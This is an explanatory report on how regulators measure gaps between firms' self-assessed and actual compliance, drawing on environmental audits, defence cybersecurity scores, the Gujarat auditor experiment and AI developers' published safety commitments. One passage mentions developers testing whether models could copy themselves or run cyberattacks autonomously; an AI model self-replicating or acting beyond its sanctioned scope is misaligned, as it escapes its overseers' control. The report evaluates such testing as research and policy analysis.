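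The firms chose to disclose, so their managers may already have decided to improve, which is a serious objection to the claim that disclosure causes improvement. It matters less to a regulator that only wants to know which firms to inspect, because disclosure can predict good behaviour without causing it. But the prediction could become less reliable if firms learned that disclosing trivial violations would keep inspectors away.

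*Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared all 551 companies that had used the Audit Policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 whose violations had come to light in other ways. Companies were more likely to use the policy for violations of reporting rules, such as failing to file required information, than for more serious violations involving emissions or permits, so a regulator could learn about a good deal of missing paperwork and still not hear about the worst pollution.

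Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that organisations with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves. Ruvinsky, in *Virtue or Else*, an article about the research, explains that firms followed through mainly because regulators were watching them, rather than because regulators had threatened them. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement.

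Together with the 2008 results, this makes a firm's past record one of the more useful guides to whether its self-assessment is accurate. But if a regulator most needs to know about firms with poor records, it can't rely on those firms to provide the information. Also, a new firm, or an existing firm under a new law, has no record to consult.

### How liability changes the incentive

The chief executives who signed Responsible Care reports risked little if the reports were wrong, whereas a US defence contractor that submits a false cybersecurity score risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act. The Act covers false claims made knowingly or in reckless disregard of the truth, so a manager can't avoid liability simply by not asking the engineers. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of any money it recovers.

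Two former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team, Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza, brought such a lawsuit in 2022. The government took over some of their claims and filed its own complaint in August 2024. The Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000* (2025) describes the settlement that ended the case. The corporation manages research contracts for the university, including some with the Department of Defense.

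According to the government, the university's Astrolavos Lab did sensitive cyber-defence research without installing, updating or running antivirus tools until December 2021. The lab also allegedly had no system security plan until at least February 2020. In December 2020, the university and the corporation submitted a score of 98 out of 110, supposedly for the whole campus. Submitting a score was a condition of winning the contracts. The government alleged that no campus-wide IT system existed and that the score was for a "fictitious" environment, not a real system that would handle the protected information.

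Someone might have scored an idealised campus network by mistake, believing that the form required it, or dishonestly, to avoid scoring the lab. The settlement does not establish which. The Department of Justice states that the claims are allegations only and that nobody has determined liability. Georgia Tech denied the claims, and in a statement quoted in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Tech settles federal lawsuit after alleged cybersecurity violations* (2025) said that the government had "mischaracterized our commitment to cybersecurity".

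Craig and Koza will receive $201,250, or 23% of the settlement. Rewards like this make exposure more likely, which probably matters as much as the size of the penalty. Suppose a contractor would earn $300,000 in profit by exaggerating its score and would lose $875,000 if caught. Exaggerating would pay, on average, as long as the chance of being caught was below

$300,000 ÷ $875,000 ≈ 34%.

Few contractors face close to a 34% chance of a government inspection. But a contractor that lies about its network usually has employees who know the truth, and any of them could sue. Real contractors also risk legal fees and the loss of future contracts, which make lying less attractive than in this example.

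The law firm Crowell & Moring's *From Yellow Jackets to Red Flags* (2025) places the settlement in a "growing list" of recoveries under the Justice Department's Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative. The list can't show how much liability has improved contractors' scores overall. Cases come to light when an insider is willing to sue, so a false score at a firm with no such insider may go unnoticed. Contractors became less confident in their scores between 2024 and 2026. Liability may have contributed to this, but so may the approach of outside assessments.

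Liability can also discourage a firm from looking for problems if its lawyers worry that an internal audit will create evidence against it. The EPA's reduced penalties are meant to counter this by making it cheaper to find and report a violation than to wait for an inspector.

### The case for self-assessment

The clearest argument for self-assessment is that it costs the regulator little. If Ofcom made 1,000 inspections a year (an invented number), it would need more than a century to visit every service it oversees. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000), an economic evaluation of the EPA's Audit Policy, compares the cost to society of self-auditing with that of relying on inspections. Self-policing reduces inspection costs but doesn't eliminate them, because the regulator still needs a credible deterrent. If the regulator stopped inspecting, it would save more money at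 first, but firms would have much less reason to report honestly.

Some of the saving also comes from shifting costs to firms. The US government estimates that a small defence contractor would still bear most of the cost of certification even without an outside assessor.

A firm's employees often know its systems better than an inspector who visits for a week, but the firm's official answer may not contain what they know. If Craig and Koza's allegations were correct, people inside Georgia Tech understood its security much better than its score suggested. Inside knowledge makes a self-assessment more accurate only if it reaches the person who signs the assessment and that person has a reason to pass on bad news.

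Many defence contractors gave themselves low scores in the CyberSheath survey, which is evidence that firms do sometimes report their own shortcomings, at least when they have to answer 110 specific questions rather than a single one about whether they are secure. Such admissions are probably more reliable than claims of full compliance, though the true scores could be even lower.

Supporters can also argue that firms learn from assessing themselves. A manager who works through a list of requirements may discover that nobody has tested the backups, and fix this before an inspector arrives. But members of Responsible Care did not reduce their emissions faster than other companies, even though the CMA held thousands of meetings each year where members could discuss problems and share solutions. King and Lenox also cite a study of 16 facilities in which Responsible Care had the most influence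 on firms that already had some kind of environmental programme. If that holds more widely, the firms that learn most from self-assessment are not the ones that most need to improve.

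## How can a regulator measure the gap?

A regulator can measure the gap by randomly choosing some firms to assess themselves and others for officials to assess with the same form. Norway's environmental agency did this with importers of goods such as toys and electronics, which can contain hazardous substances. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) describes the experiment, which covered about 2,000 firms. The agency randomly selected some to fill in the form and post it back, and others for a visit in which an official filled it in. Staff at the agency's office then decided whether each form revealed a violation.

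They found at least one violation in 30% of the 420 self-audits and 54% of the 114 visits. Because chance decided which firms received a visit, the two groups should have broken the rules about equally often. The difference of 24 percentage points therefore estimates how much the agency missed by letting firms fill in the form themselves. (Telle writes that self-audits detected violations in 80% fewer firms, but the percentages imply 44% fewer.)

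The agency did not visit the self-auditing firms at the same time, so the experiment estimates a net gap rather than an overstatement rate. It also cannot distinguish firms that hid violations from firms that did not know the rules.

### What each method can show

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire asking for opinions | Confidence, confusion about the rules | Whether any control exists |
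| Questionnaire asking for facts | Specific claims that an inspector can test later | Mistakes and lies, until someone tests the claims |
| Questionnaire asking for evidence | Whether the firm can produce a record | Unfavourable records that the firm leaves out |
| Knowledge test or scenario | Misreadings of the law | Whether the firm's systems follow the law |
| Open interview or walkthrough | How staff make decisions in practice | How typical the examples are |
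| Information notice | Data that outsiders cannot see | Anything the firm never recorded |
| Document review | Whether the firm recorded its reasoning | Whether staff follow the document |
| Unannounced test | What a user or inspector meets that day | Other days, and systems out of view |
| Comparison with an independent estimate | Large errors in a firm's totals | Which figure is wrong, if definitions differ |
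| Measurement of outcomes | Whether harm has changed | Which firm or rule changed it |

The three kinds of questionnaire differ in how easily someone could prove an answer wrong. "How well prepared are you?" has no wrong answer, whereas "On what date did you last test your age check?" does, and asking the firm to attach the results lets the regulator start checking immediately. But more demanding questions take longer to answer, and a firm with nothing to attach may not reply at all. A regulator that asks for evidence may therefore get better answers, but from a less typical group of firms.

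A scenario can test whether someone knows how to apply a rule. For example, a regulator could describe a site with a challenge age of 25 whose software estimates that a visitor is 22, and ask an employee what should happen next. An employee who would let the visitor in has misunderstood the challenge age. The correct answer is to require a second check, but an employee can know this even if the site's software lets the visitor in.

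In a walkthrough, the interviewer asks the firm to follow a real case from beginning to end. Staff might have to show when a user's complaint arrived, who read it, what they decided and what happened to the post. The interviewer should choose the complaint, or preferably several at random, from the firm's log, because a firm choosing its own example will probably pick one it handled well.

A regulator can also ask a compliance manager and an engineer the same questions separately. If the manager says that every visitor gets an age check and the engineer says that the mobile site skips it, the regulator knows to test the mobile site. If they agree, they may both be right, or the engineer may have seen the manager's answers beforehand.

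Document reviews are convenient for regulators, partly because reviewers can do them from an office. Telle's *The threat of regulatory environmental inspection* discusses why inspectors often emphasise institutional requirements over emissions. It finds no effect on emissions and argues that the agency should reconsider this emphasis.

A regulator can check the same claim in several ways. American defence assessors already do this by examining documents, interviewing staff and testing a control.

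### Rewriting a weak question

"Have you implemented the Act?" asks about many duties at once and lets each respondent decide what counts as implementation. For a pornography site's duty to check ages, a regulator could ask these questions instead:

| Question | How to check the answer |
|---|---|
| What does a new visitor from the UK see before the age check? | Visit the site from a UK connection with no saved login |
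| Which methods can a visitor use to prove their age? | Try each of them, and try to enter without any |
| If you estimate age from a face scan, what estimated age lets a visitor in without a second check? | Inspect the settings and test the scan on adults of known ages |
| Last month, how many people started a check, passed it, failed it or gave up? | Compare the answer with the age-check supplier's logs |
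| When did someone last try to trick the check, and what happened? | Read the test report and repeat some of the attempts |
| Who can switch the check off, and when was it last off? | Interview an engineer and read the log of changes |

The regulator can also compare the answers with each other. If a site reports a million UK visitors in a month but only 200 age checks, it should explain the difference. There may be a good explanation, such as most visitors having passed a check earlier and stayed logged in.

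The questions should allow "don't know" as an answer, since otherwise they would encourage guessing. That answer is also useful, because a manager who doesn't know when the check was last off is probably the wrong person to certify that it is always on, even if they are competent at their job.

These questions don't produce a single percentage, so before sending them out, the regulator should decide which combination of answers counts as a claim to comply. For example, a firm might have to say that it uses a capable age-check method, applies it to every UK visitor, and shows no pornography before the check. If the regulator waits until it has the answers, it could choose a definition that makes the sector look better or worse.

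### Surveying 500 firms and inspecting 100

In an invented example, 500 firms answer the questions and 300 of them (60%) claim to comply. The regulator can afford only 100 inspections, so it randomly picks 60 of those claiming compliance and 40 of the other firms.

| | Firms surveyed | Firms inspected | Found to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to comply | 300 | 60 | 36 (60%) |
| Do not claim to comply | 200 | 40 | 4 (10%) |

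To estimate compliance among all 500 firms, the regulator multiplies each group's result by that group's share of the survey:

estimated compliance = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40%

The net gap is 60% − 40%, or 20 percentage points. The overstatement rate is 24 ÷ 60, which is coincidentally also 40%.

Inspecting firms that say they don't comply makes the estimates more accurate. If the regulator had assumed that all of these firms were right, it would have estimated compliance at 36% and the net gap at 24 points.

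A different random selection of 100 firms would have given a slightly different answer. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one selection to another. If a share *p* of *n* inspected firms comply, the variance of that share is *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*. The regulator multiplies each group's variance by the square of the group's share of the survey, adds the two results and takes the square root:

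claimants: 0.6² × (0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 60) = 0.00144

other firms: 0.4² × (0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 40) = 0.00036

standard error = √(0.00144 + 0.00036) ≈ 0.042

The standard error is about 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, so true compliance is probably between 32% and 48%. The net gap has the same standard error, because the regulator knows exactly how many of the 500 firms claimed to comply. The interval for the gap is about 12 to 28 points.

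The overstatement rate is less certain because it depends on only 60 inspections. Its standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 60), or about 6 percentage points, which gives an interval of roughly 28% to 52%. A hundred inspections are enough to establish that this sector overstates its compliance, but not to measure a small improvement the following year. Halving the standard errors would require four times as many inspections.

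### Suspicious firms and silent ones

These calculations work only if inspectors visit firms at random. Suppose 100 of the 300 claimants have attracted complaints from the public, and only 20 of those 100 comply. Of the other 200 claimants, 160 comply. The true overstatement rate is still 40%. But if inspectors make all 60 visits to firms with complaints, they will confirm only about 12 claims and report an overstatement rate of 80%. Estimated compliance would fall from 40% to

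0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 16%.

The estimate would be far too low even if every inspection were accurate. Telle explains that this problem affects much of the research on enforcement because agencies direct their inspections at firms they already suspect.

A regulator doesn't have to stop following up complaints to get a fair estimate. It could inspect 40 claimants with complaints and 20 without, choosing randomly within each group. It would expect to find compliance rates of 20% and 80%. Firms with complaints make up a third of claimants, so the weighted average is

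⅓ × 0.2 + ⅔ × 0.8 = 60%,

which is the correct share of claimants that comply.

Firms that don't answer the survey cause a worse problem. Suppose the regulator wrote to 1,000 firms and only the 500 in the example replied. About 200 of those comply. Compliance among all 1,000 could then be anywhere from about 20%, if none of the other firms comply, to about 70%, if all of them do. Inspecting more of the firms that replied would not narrow this range.

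The regulator would have to inspect some of the silent firms. If it inspected 50 at random and found that five complied, it could estimate that 50 of the 500 silent firms comply, and that overall compliance is 25%.

In Norway, a few firms failed to return their self-audits. The following year, the agency obtained audits from 31 of these firms, and they were about as likely to be breaking the rules as firms it had not selected the year before. This is reassuring, but the sample is small and excludes firms that never submitted an audit.

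### Did the rule cause the change?

If compliance rises after a new rule takes effect, the cause could be cheaper technology, bad publicity or firms copying each other rather than the rule itself. Asking firms why they changed helps only a little, because their managers may not know what they would have done without the rule.

A simple before-and-after comparison can badly mislead. In *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, Ho and Elias (2019) point out a problem with the leading study of restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles. California's largest salmonella outbreak had struck the south of the state before the city introduced the grades, so illness would probably have fallen anyway.

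Researchers can reduce this problem by also measuring the change among firms that the rule did not affect. In an invented example, compliance rises from 40% to 60% among firms under a new rule and from 30% to 42% among similar firms outside it. The rule's estimated effect is

(60 − 40) − (42 − 30) = 8 percentage points.

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Nobody can observe whether this assumption is true, but it is more believable if the two groups had been changing at the same rate for several years before the rule.

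*Audit Centralization and Audit Quality* used this method to study audits of Chinese cities. In 2016, provincial governments in six provinces took control of the budgets and staffing of city audits. Detection of suspicious spending rose by more than 50% relative to other provinces. It also rose in cities that kept auditors appointed before 2016, which suggests that better incentives and resources mattered more than new staff.

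A rule that takes effect at different times in different places also allows a comparison. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* examines a reform that replaced auditors chosen by local politicians with auditors assigned at random. Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement* explains that each municipality switched only when its current auditor's term expired, so the researcher could compare municipalities that had switched with those still waiting. Municipalities with randomly assigned auditors improved their budget surpluses and repaid more debt.

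A regulator can plan such a comparison in advance. King County, which includes Seattle, introduced its restaurant ratings in phases and built an experiment into the schedule. Ho and Elias report that after 18 months the ratings had no appreciable effect on foodborne illness or hospital admissions.

Ofcom could not have used the same design for age checks on pornography sites without leaving some children unprotected for longer, and Parliament applied the duties to every provider anyway. Researchers could instead compare how the same sites treat visitors from the UK and from a country without such a law. If a site responded to the UK law by checking every visitor's age, wherever they were, the comparison would underestimate the law's effect.

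Inspections can also change the behaviour they measure. In the Norwegian experiment, officials found violations at 41% of firms that had not had an audit the year before and at 26% of those that had. The reduction was larger after an official's visit than after a self-audit. A letter announcing more frequent audits had no effect. A regulator that inspects the same firms every year may therefore see them improve partly because of its visits, and conclude that the whole sector is improving. Adding newly chosen firms each year would let the regulator compare firms it has already inspected with firms it has not.

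### The Gujarat experiment

All of these estimates assume that inspectors report what they find. This assumption is weakest when the firm chooses and pays its inspector. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative to that arrangement with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Starting in 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution had to hire private auditors, who were supposed to visit each plant three times a year, measure its pollution and send the regulator a report. The safeguards were strict on paper. The regulator could decertify an auditor who filed a false report, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row.

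Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Most were textile plants, where a proper audit would cost around 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

The researchers studied 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly placed 233 of them under a new system with four main changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
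- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

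The other 240 plants continued to hire their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of these plants, without having told the auditors that rechecks were possible.

The rechecks exposed the old system as very unreliable. At plants that hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7% exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution. The rechecks found that 59% did. The auditors also placed a remarkable number of plants just below the limit:

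| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Independent rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditors | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Day-to-day variation in a plant's emissions could explain why two honestly reported readings differ, but not why readings cluster just below the limit in auditors' reports and are spread out when someone else takes them.

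At plants that hired their own auditors, about 85% of the auditors' readings across all pollutants showed compliance, compared with 56% of the rechecks. Given this net gap of 29 points, at least 29 of every 85 compliant readings must have conflicted with the recheck, so the overstatement rate was at least 34%.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement came mostly from the auditors' incentives rather than from hiring more honest auditors. The improvement was incomplete, though, because auditors under the new system still reported far more readings just below the limit than the rechecks found.

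About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mainly because of lower water pollution. However, the share of readings within legal limits rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could easily have been due to chance.

Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. This makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to fear reporting truthfully. The average reduction also depends on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings lowered the estimate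 to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not measure how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but every auditor under the new system became eligible for it at the same time. The experiment was also too short to rule out that auditors would eventually bribe or befriend the people who rechecked their work.

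Each year, roughly 30% of the plants submitted no audit. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, among plants that hired their own auditors, especially dirty ones tended not to submit. A regulator that surveys firms faces the same problem, because the firms that don't respond may be the ones with the worst practices.

The researchers estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced about $7,300 in benefits, but they call these figures far from definitive. In 2015, Gujarat introduced software across the state that assigns auditors at random, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the researchers' own network. The municipal and Chinese studies also support making auditors more independent, though they concerned public finances and did not repeat Gujarat's combination of reforms.

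The Gujarat results strengthen the case for rechecking a random sample of private assessments of American defence contractors, though the results don't prove that the assessors are lenient.

### Do inspectors agree with each other?

Independent inspectors can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. In King County, food inspectors visited restaurants in pairs for one day a week and scored health code violations separately before comparing notes. Ho and Elias report that the paired inspectors recorded major violations differently in 60% of inspections. The inspectors agreed about the food risks but disagreed about what to write down.

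An inspector's judgement can also depend on the time of day and on the previous inspection. Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors schedules could end many violations* (2018) reports that inspectors working late seemed to rush and be less meticulous, and that inspectors were stricter after finding more violations than usual at their previous stop. A regulator can reduce these effects by limiting late visits and randomising the order in which inspectors visit firms.

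A high rate of agreement can sound better than it is. If two inspectors each pass 90% of sites at random, without looking at them, they will both pass 81% and both fail 1%. They will therefore agree 82% of the time. A common statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If the inspectors actually agree on 90% of sites, then

kappa = (90 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82) ≈ 0.44.

The two raters' agreement exceeds chance by less than half of the possible margin. Even a perfect kappa of 1 would show only that they agree, because both might overlook the same broken control.

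To find out how often inspectors are wrong, a regulator can send a more thorough team to recheck a random sample of their visits. It can then correct the overstatement rate. Suppose the rechecks show that ordinary inspectors catch 80% of false claims but wrongly fail 10% of compliant firms. In the survey of 500 firms, the inspectors failed 40% of the claimants they visited. The corrected overstatement rate is

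(0.40 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) ≈ 43%.

The correction is small here because the two kinds of error mostly cancel out. In the previous section's example, which had the same error rates, the formula corrects the inspector's 17% to the true 10%.

Better training can reduce the errors. King County randomly assigned half of its inspectors to the joint visits, which lasted four months. The visits increased the number of violations these inspectors detected by 17% to 19% and made the inspectors more consistent with each other. The county also wrote clearer standards for common violations that inspectors had scored inconsistently, and later extended the joint visits to all its inspectors. Daniel Ho's earlier article *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) argues that simpler criteria also help, and cites nursing home inspections as a case where complicated criteria had made inspectors inconsistent.

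Publishing inspection results may make them less accurate. When King County began displaying restaurant ratings, its inspectors recorded fewer critical violations, but observers independent of the restaurants found no appreciable change in risky food handling. Ho and Elias concluded that the ratings had made the inspectors more lenient. A regulator relying only on its inspectors' records might have concluded that kitchens were getting safer.

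## How do AI developers score against their own published promises?

Most ways of measuring an implementation gap require some access to the firm, but researchers who assess AI developers usually have to work from what the companies publish. This lets them measure only a disclosure gap, the difference between what a company promised to do and what it has publicly shown it does. A large disclosure gap therefore doesn't prove that a company has broken its promises.

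### Where developers describe their safety practice

AI developers describe their safety work in several places, and outsiders check each of them to a different extent:

- Researchers can score the text of a frontier safety framework, but the text can't show whether staff follow it. Few frameworks promise much checking inside the company either. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, gave seven of 12 companies a score of zero for involving internal auditors.
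- A system card is the company's own account of a model. Some developers also let outside experts test the model before release. But reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its own safety evaluations.
- Companies also answer questionnaires from outsiders. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, sends one to the companies it grades. It publishes the answers but cannot verify them.
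- The G7 group of large economies agreed a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 under what it calls the Hiroshima process. Companies can report on their practices through a voluntary framework run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which published a synthesis of the reports in September 2025. Comparing the reports can show how companies' claims differ, but not whether the claims are true. The Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for submitting one, which is easy to confirm but proves only that the company took part.

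### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept the commitments.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined what all 16 companies had publicly shown by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. A company earned a point if its own published documents contained enough evidence that it had met the indicator. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count. The researchers searched by hand and used Perplexity, an AI search service, to find documents they had missed.

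Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team discussed the rest. If both awarded points about as often as the final scores imply, they would have agreed about half the time by chance, so kappa would be roughly

(76 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) ≈ 0.5.

Agreement between the scorers was only moderate, and Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. The scorers initially disagreed about an average of seven indicators per company, so small differences in the final scores mean little. OpenAI came first with 83% and Anthropic second with 80%, a difference of one indicator. Apple came last with 13%.

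The average was 53%, according to the results section of the published paper. (The abstracts of its different versions give 52%, 53% or 54%.) The disclosure gap was therefore about 47%. It varied greatly between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 100% (14 companies) |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limitations and risks | 64% | 100% (Anthropic) |
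| Research risks to society | 55% | 100% (Google) |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 50% | 100% (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities and other risks | 35% | 100% (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% (six companies) |
| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 34% | 100% (Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI) |
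| Protect model weights | 17% | 67% (Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI) |

The 92% average for labelling is inflated because many of the companies made no audio or image models, so they had nothing to label and got full marks. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, which was still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Public reporting is the only one of the eight commitments that required companies to publish anything. A company could have fulfilled the other seven privately. If the researchers couldn't find the information a company had promised to report, either the company had broken this commitment or they had overlooked a document. OpenAI, for example, lost points for not adequately reporting its flagship model's limitations or suitable uses.

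The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The members may have better safety practices, be better at documenting them, or both. The Forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments. All six members were also among the first seven companies to sign, so the effect of membership can't be separated from that of signing early.

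### Companies that thought they had complied

Several companies published their own accounts of how they had met the commitments, and Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed with them. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but the researchers counted only information shared beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find security flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

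Neither company had necessarily said anything false. As with tick-box age checks, Meta and the researchers disagreed about the standard rather than the facts. The White House had not specified what evidence would be enough.

The scoring could also be generous, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, received a point on child protection for working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevented it from detecting some child sexual exploitation.

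A company's score can depend heavily on how its promise is read, as bug bounties show. In 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman's criticism that OpenAI's bug bounty programme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks on that commitment. OpenAI may have broadened its programme in the meantime, or Wang's team may have read the promise more loosely. Stein-Perlman thought the wording so vague that a bounty excluding many model problems arguably complied with it.

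Asking a company directly can sometimes settle what its documents leave open. The White House commitments said companies would give significant attention to whether their models could copy themselves. Meta did not appear to test for this, and when Transformer asked, a spokesperson confirmed that it did not do so specifically. The spokesperson added that Meta did assess whether its models could carry out cyberattacks autonomously, which could be considered a precursor to self-copying. Wang and colleagues later did not give Meta the point for covering all the listed risks.

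### Why a zero for weight security is hard to interpret

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so the companies promised the White House to protect unreleased weights. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that a company stored its weights securely, had a programme to detect insider threats, and gave access only to staff who needed it.

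With three indicators and 16 companies, there were 48 possible points. The companies earned eight of them, or 17%, and 11 companies earned none. (The results section gives the average as 22.9%, but the scores of the individual companies yield 17%.)

Some companies with good security probably missed points. Anthropic earned points for secure storage and for its insider-threat programme, but not for limiting access to the weights. A company that watches for theft by its own employees is unlikely to let all of them copy the weights, so the missing point more likely means that the researchers found no adequate public statement about access.

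However, a company that had never thought about theft would publish just as little and would also score zero. The promise also made little sense for some of the companies. Wang and colleagues note that the White House asked companies that largely did not develop models to protect model weights, just as it asked the others.

Companies also have a legitimate reason for secrecy, because a detailed description of their defences could help a thief. This justifies withholding technical details but probably not complete silence. A company can say that it restricts access to its weights without explaining how, and at least one company had published enough to earn each of the three points.

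The companies that scored 67% are not much easier to judge. OpenAI and Microsoft both said they had created a secure research environment and controlled access to it. Wang and colleagues accepted these statements as evidence, as their method required, but did not inspect either company's computers. The share of the 48 protections actually in place could be anywhere from 17% to 100% if every published statement is true, and could be lower than 17% if some are false. The scores that US defence contractors give themselves are better evidence, because contractors risk a lawsuit if they misreport.

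The Future of Life Institute does not grade how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose enough about it. This avoids penalising a company for being discreet, but a developer with terrible security could still get the highest grade. Wang and colleagues' method could instead give a low score to a developer that has good security but discloses little about it.

### How much do safety frameworks promise?

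At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a pledge to develop frameworks for managing severe risks. Publishing a framework is among the few promises that anyone can check. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu) had not published one by June 2026. They may have written one for internal use, but one aim of the commitments was sufficient transparency to outsiders.

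Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed what companies committed to do in the 12 frameworks published by late 2025. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave supporting quotations and reasons for each score. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

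They also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that copied the best commitment its competitors had made on every point would score 54%:

| Subject | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who makes decisions and who audits them | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks, such as safeguards and security | 21% | 54% |
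| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis of risks, such as how much risk is acceptable | 17% | 39% |

The peer ceiling partly answers the objection that comparing a new industry with nuclear power is unfair. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural when AI companies have had so little time to develop their methods. But the largest difference between the median and the ceiling is in governance, where companies could copy each other or older industries without waiting for new research. For example, only Anthropic documented in detail anything like an executive responsible for risk, and the median score for having one was zero.

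Anthropic's score of 34% means that the text of its framework contains about a third of what the researchers looked for. They assessed whether commitments were present, not whether companies carried them out. They also did not score the frameworks against the Seoul commitments or the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which has its own criteria for the frameworks that signatories must submit. Anthropic's percentage on either of those could be higher or lower.

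Vague promises also make a disclosure gap harder to measure. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development. Suppose one company promises to stop training a model if a named test finds that it could help someone make a biological weapon, while another promises to consider appropriate measures. An outsider could catch only the first company breaking its promise. A researcher who counted broken promises would therefore be more likely to find one at the first company, even though it has the better framework.

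Companies can also close the gap between their promises and their conduct by changing the promises. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Anthropic's framework, for example, no longer promises a unilateral pause, and whether the company considers pausing now depends partly on its competitors.

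A company could defend this by arguing that if it paused alone, less careful competitors would overtake it. The reviewers worried that if every company waits for the others, standards will fall everywhere. Both arguments may be right. A company that carries on training may have kept its current promise while breaking its original one, so an assessor has to say which version of the framework a score refers to. Stelling and colleagues add that when a company doesn't list and justify its changes, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards.

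### Is the industry becoming less transparent?

The White House study used evidence only up to December 2024, before many of today's models existed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual assessment by a team at Stanford University, covers a later period. It scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models' development, capabilities and use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

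Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* cautions that the 2025 edition was the first to update the original indicators, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test. The average also included companies scored for the first time, but their inclusion cannot explain why Meta's and Mistral's own scores fell.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 13 companies in 2025 (Stanford University, 2025). According to Stanford CRFM's index, the four that sold mainly to other businesses earned on average about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing how they built their models. This may be because business customers ask more questions before they buy. With only four companies in the group, though, the difference could also come from the policies of one or two of them.

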